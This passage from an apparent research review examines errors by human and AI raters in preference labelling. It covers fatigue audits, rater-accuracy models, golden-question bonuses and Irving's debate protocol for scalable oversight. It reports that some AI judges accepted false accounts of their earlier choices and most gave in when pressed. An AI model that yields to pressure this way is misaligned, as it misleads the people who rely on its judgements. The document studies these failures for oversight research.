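Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under prolonged strain prefer answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice, and they propose an audit to detect this effect. If the strain comes from other work, such as labelling violent material, a rater's choices should shift after those assignments. If it comes from distressing prompts in the preference task itself, her choices should shift within a session as she sees more of them.

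Datasets rarely record strain, so an analyst would have to estimate it from the share of sensitive prompts a rater has recently seen, the length of her sessions and the gaps between her labels. The hypothesis that strain affects labels would be weaker if label patterns stayed stable over time once the analyst had accounted for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. It would also be weaker if raters' choices didn't drift within sessions, or if simple operational changes explained the drift. Stable labels would not rule out strain, though, because raters under the same strain throughout would show no drift.

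The rest of the audit examines models instead of labels. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, with at least five answers to each prompt from every model. One measure compares the number of sentences that validate the user's feelings, V, with the number that redirect the user towards advice or help, R:

validation-to-redirection ratio = (V + 1) / (R + 1)

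An answer with four validating sentences and one sentence of advice scores 2.5. If the hypothesis is right, scores should be high for prompts about distress and close to normal for neutral ones. If developers had simply trained the model to be warm, scores should rise more evenly across both kinds of prompt.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B, taken from successive stages of its training. Because the AI system GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in the model's preference training, the pilot can test whether the measures work, but not whether strained human raters caused a pattern. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and they report no results from the pilot or from real RLHF data.

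### Estimating each rater's accuracy

When several people label the same pair, a company can combine their labels by majority vote, but this gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential alternative that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to record each label for each correct answer. A rater who favors the left answer might record "left" for 95% of the pairs where the left answer is better and for 15% of the pairs where the right answer is better.

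The model chooses the label k that maximises

ln P(k) + Σᵢ ln P(label from rater i | correct label k)

where P(k) is how common label k is. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and chooses the left answer, while two others are right 60% of the time and choose the right one. If both sides are equally likely to be better, the odds in favour of the left answer are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The model therefore sides with the one accurate rater against the majority.

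The model can estimate these accuracies without any gold labels, because accurate raters agree with each other more often. If two raters are right with probabilities a and b, make independent errors and don't lean towards one side, then

2 × P(they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, Ana and Cara on 66%, and Ben and Cara on 62%. If they all do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara.

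Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree fails if they share errors. If the raters all favour the shorter answer when they are tired, they will agree more often, and the estimate of their accuracy will be too high. The method also needs several labels for many of the pairs, and preference projects often pay for only one label per pair.

The model also keeps each rater's confusion matrix fixed. If a rater does half her labeling when fresh, with 90% accuracy, and half when tired, with 70% accuracy, the model treats her as 80% accurate throughout and gives all her labels a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.4. The right weights would be 2.2 for her fresh labels and 0.8 for her tired ones.

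### When accuracy changes

The model by Donmez and colleagues lets a rater's accuracy drift gradually. A hidden-state model instead assumes that the rater switches between unobserved states, and it estimates her state from her labels.

Suppose an alert rater is right 95% of the time and a rater who has lapsed guesses. An alert rater has a 2% chance of lapsing before each new item, and a lapsed one has an 8% chance of recovering, so she spends 20% of the time in a lapse. If she then fails a gold item, the probability that she has lapsed is

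0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 71%

The probability falls to 66% by the next item, because she may have recovered. If that item is also gold and she fails it, the probability rises to 95%. The table shows how the two failures affect the weight of the ordinary labels that follow, if the company has no other evidence.

| Label | Chance that she has lapsed | Expected accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
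| No gold items nearby | 20% | 86% | 1.8 |
| Just after the two failures | 88% | 56% | 0.2 |
| 10 items after the second failure | 46% | 74% | 1.1 |
| 30 items after the second failure | 23% | 85% | 1.7 |

The labels before the first failure get less weight in the same way. The company could also pay someone else to relabel the nearby pairs. But if both gold items were about drug doses, the rater may have failed them because she knows no pharmacology, and her labels on nearby jokes may be fine. So the gold items should cover several topics.

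*Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* tests whether modelling changes in raters' attention makes combined labels more accurate. With the simulated labels described earlier, its model was 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points more accurate on four datasets than the same model without attention. Those labels fit the model's assumptions, so gains on real labels could be smaller. The content of the items mattered more than attention. On the original labels, the version without attention, which assumes that similar items have similar labels, beat majority voting by 5 to 19 points.

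Wang and colleagues provide evidence from real work, using six million time-stamped labels from 2,413 workers over about six months. The workers answered questions such as which of three gestures differed most from the others. Wang and colleagues calculated accuracy on each set of tasks for two workers with over 50,000 labels each. Accuracy on one set correlated at more than 0.3 with accuracy on the sets soon after it, so a worker who did unusually well on one set tended to do well on the next few.

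They also ran 11 methods of combining labels on all the data together and then on each task set separately. Nine methods did better on separate sets, one did worse, and majority voting stayed the same. The best method's accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7%, which removed about 30% of its errors. Each set contained only one task type, so part of the gain could come from workers being better at some types than others. But grouping the data by task type alone raised that method's accuracy only to 95.4%, which suggests that changes over time or other differences between sets also matter.

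Most sets took between an hour and a day, so these results do not show fatigue within a session. The correct labels came partly from algorithms that combined the workers' own labels, which could hide errors the workers shared. The sample also included only two heavily active workers.

### A state that never changes

None of these models can detect a state that stays the same. Suppose every rater has two minutes per pair and is right 80% of the time as a result. Less skilled raters with plenty of time could produce the same labels. A hidden-state model would find a single state with 80% accuracy, because the data contain no period of higher accuracy for comparison.

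Gold items would show that 20% of the labels are wrong, but not that the time limit is the cause. To find that out, the company has to change the limit for some raters. Similarly, if a whole workforce is always under strain, gold items would show the errors, but the company has to change the strain for some raters to find out whether it is the cause. If the strain makes everyone favour the same wrong answers, a model that estimates raters' accuracy without gold labels will rate these raters as highly accurate.

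### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Errors it could reduce | Main cost | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different random order for each rater | Errors that the schedule concentrates on one topic | Very little | Spreads fatigue evenly instead of reducing it |
| Shorter sessions | Fatigue | More raters or fewer labels | Doesn't supply missing knowledge |
| More time per pair | Time pressure, and some gaps in knowledge if raters can look things up | Pay for the extra time | Raters may not use it |
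| Matching experts to items | Missing expertise, and some persuasion | Specialists' pay and more complicated scheduling | Experts also get tired |
| Several raters in different conditions | Errors that the raters don't share | Two or more times as many labels | A majority can still be wrong |
| Golden questions with a bonus | Low effort | Checks and bonuses | Doesn't help a rater who is trying but lacks knowledge |
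| AI assistance | Missing knowledge and heavy reading | The system and time to use it | Raters may accept bad advice |

Random order takes little enough effort to be the default, unless raters need to follow a conversation in sequence. Matching can be inexpensive if the company already employs the right people, like the chemist and the lawyer in the earlier example.

Shorter sessions and extra time cost more, so the company has to weigh better labels against more labels. Suppose a change cuts the error rate from 14% to 5%, and the errors favour neither answer. When two answers are nearly equal, each new label is worth about 1.56 old ones, so the change is worthwhile if it raises the cost per label by less than 56%. The change can be worth much more if the errors favour one answer, because collecting more labels doesn't remove that bias.

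Extra time may not help equally on every pair. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, and spend longer on the choices in between. The agenda's open questions include whether people do this when they judge AI answers, and what happens when labels are weighted by raters' confidence or raters discuss a pair before they decide.

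Adding raters works well for independent errors. If three raters each have a 14% chance of error, the majority is wrong only 5.3% of the time. But if a fluent wrong answer persuades each of them 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time. Labels from raters in different offices, at different times of day and from different professions are therefore more useful than three labels from the same shift.

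AI assistance could save raters reading time and help when they lack knowledge. Given the results of Jain and colleagues, a company could start by showing raters only quotations and search results, without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

### Golden questions and bonuses

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose paying raters a bonus for doing well on gold items, which they call golden questions. They argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary pairs. To find candidates, they use a reward model to estimate the probability that people prefer one response to the other, and take the pairs where that probability is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then check the selection. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, when the model was among its most confident 10% of pairs, its prediction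 matched the human label more than 90% of the time.

One study tested two kinds of checks on 90 online raters: golden questions, which have known answers, and instructions such as "Please select the first option." Raters who passed all the golden questions were more accurate on the remaining pairs than raters who failed at least one. The gap was smaller for the instructions. An obvious instruction may catch someone who isn't reading at all, but a rater can follow it and still skim the answers.

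However, the selection method tends to choose easy pairs, so it may miss fatigue that mainly affects hard ones. A reward model trained on tired or persuaded raters may also assign high confidence to the wrong answer. Unless an expert notices, the company would then reward raters for repeating the error.

Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred questions. Suppose the company pays a bonus for getting at least 90% right. With 50 questions, a rater who is right 95% of the time gets the bonus 96% of the time, but one who is right 86% of the time gets it 28% of the time. With 100 questions, the second rater's chance falls to 16%. Their theory also predicts that raters will adjust their effort to the test. A rater comfortably above the threshold can work less hard, do slightly worse and still expect the bonus, so adding questions helps less than it would if her effort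 were fixed.

Raters have good reasons to object to this kind of monitoring. A rater can lose pay because the company's gold label is wrong. If the company treats slow responses as idleness, it punishes raters who stop to look up a dose. A rater could also lose future work because of detailed records of breaks and lapses. Harsh rules can drive workers away, as the strict accuracy threshold did in the experiment by Hata and colleagues. Using the records to schedule breaks and letting raters challenge gold labels would answer some of these objections.

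### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and a company can start each comparison in a new conversation so that earlier pairs have no influence. But Wu found that AI judgements can also depend on the situation. He had 15 language models choose between two answers from HH-RLHF and explain their choices, using 200 pairs for each test. He then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other answer.

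Nine of the models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Models were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak. In another test, Wu identified the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

Some models seemed to rely on their written explanation to notice the false account. When the models had first given a label without an explanation, four of the 15 accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still noticed the false account almost every time, and Wu suggests that they went back to the original answers.

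These rates do not show whether AI judges are better or worse than people, because the models could still see their first response, while the people in Wu's choice blindness experiment saw only the swapped answer. The 91.4% is also not an error rate for AI labels, since in ordinary use nobody argues with the judge after each comparison. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

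A more serious problem is that copies of one model share the same biases. If a judge favours long answers, running it a thousand times will not reveal the bias, just as a constant time limit would not show up in human labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a judge could also pass its bias on to models trained on its choices. Wu cites a scoring error in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of answers scored by AI. People found the error only by inspecting the data manually, months after its release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. AI judges therefore need gold items too, preferably labelled by well-rested specialists.

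### Debate when some answers are wrong

The remedies so far try to reduce or find errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, instead proposes a way to tolerate errors without knowing where they are. It applies to debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question too difficult for a person to judge directly, and the argument narrows to simpler questions that a person can answer.

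Irving, writing for UK AISI, models the person as a random function:

H: X → ΔY

For each question in X, H gives a probability distribution over the possible answers in Y. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. The debate then works as follows:

1. Alice, one AI system, argues that a statement is true, and Bob, another, tries to refute it.
2. Bob chooses a rule that picks out questions on which he will reject the human answer. The rule may cover at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.
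3. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice and Bob both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if the answers to any fraction ε of the questions were wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change 10 answers. If Alice relies on a single answer, Bob changes it and wins. If she has 11 independent lines of evidence, each sufficient on its own and based on a different question, Bob must leave at least one intact.

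A complete list of the questions Bob would reject could be too long to write out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, question by question, whether it would reject the human answer. Testing the copy on questions drawn from μ would show whether it rejects too many answers. But the copy would have to work out much of Bob's strategy in advance, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid this.

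The choice of μ also matters. People may be reliable on the questions they normally encounter but unreliable on the strange ones that skilled debaters would steer them towards. These strange questions could be less than a fraction ε of what people normally encounter and still make up most of a debate.

### When the errors depend on the rater's state

H depends only on the question. Suppose instead that errors also depend on the rater's state, so that a rested rater is wrong on 1% of questions and an exhausted rater is wrong on 30%, including the same 1%. If raters are exhausted 10% of the time, the average error rate is 3.9%, which seems safe if ε is 5%.

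The debate can still work if each question goes to a different rater and the raters' states are independent. The extra 29% of questions get a wrong answer only one time in ten, so asking several raters and taking the majority answer corrects most of those errors. The remaining errors are mainly on the 1% of questions that rested raters also get wrong.

If one rater answers every question in a debate, her state is the same throughout. In one debate in ten she is exhausted and wrong on 30% of the questions, six times the error rate ε that the protocol allows. Asking her again doesn't help, because she is still exhausted. Raising ε to 30% would cover her errors, but Alice might then be unable to prove anything. Dividing the questions among raters who work at different times and places would be better.

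A debater could also cause the bad state, for example by making long, tedious arguments until the rater stops reading carefully. Her answers would then depend on the earlier debate as well as the question, so H would have to include her history in this case.

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, objected that experiments can't establish ε because many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer. Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a team of experts with extra time. If μ is also known, comparing those answers with ordinary ones gives some information about ε. Gold items work on the same principle, and a company could use them to estimate ε separately for rested and tired raters.

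Irving also suggested increasing ε until the system stops making useful progress, then reducing it a little. He admitted this option "isn't amazing". It would show how much error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, but not whether people make fewer errors than that.

Wei Dai also worried that Bob's allowance might be too generous. For example, all the questions about one medicine may be far less than 1% of the questions people could ask. Bob could then reject every human answer about that medicine, and Alice could not use any of them to prove the right dose, even though ε is small on average.

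Irving explains elsewhere that debate is a way to speed up a very large computation that consults people along the way. Training good debaters therefore doesn't fix the problem if people's biases would make that computation unsafe even when run in full, although some protocols may be able to tolerate certain kinds of error. He expects people to be too optimistic about whether new safety schemes will work, and people who aren't exhausted could make that mistake too.
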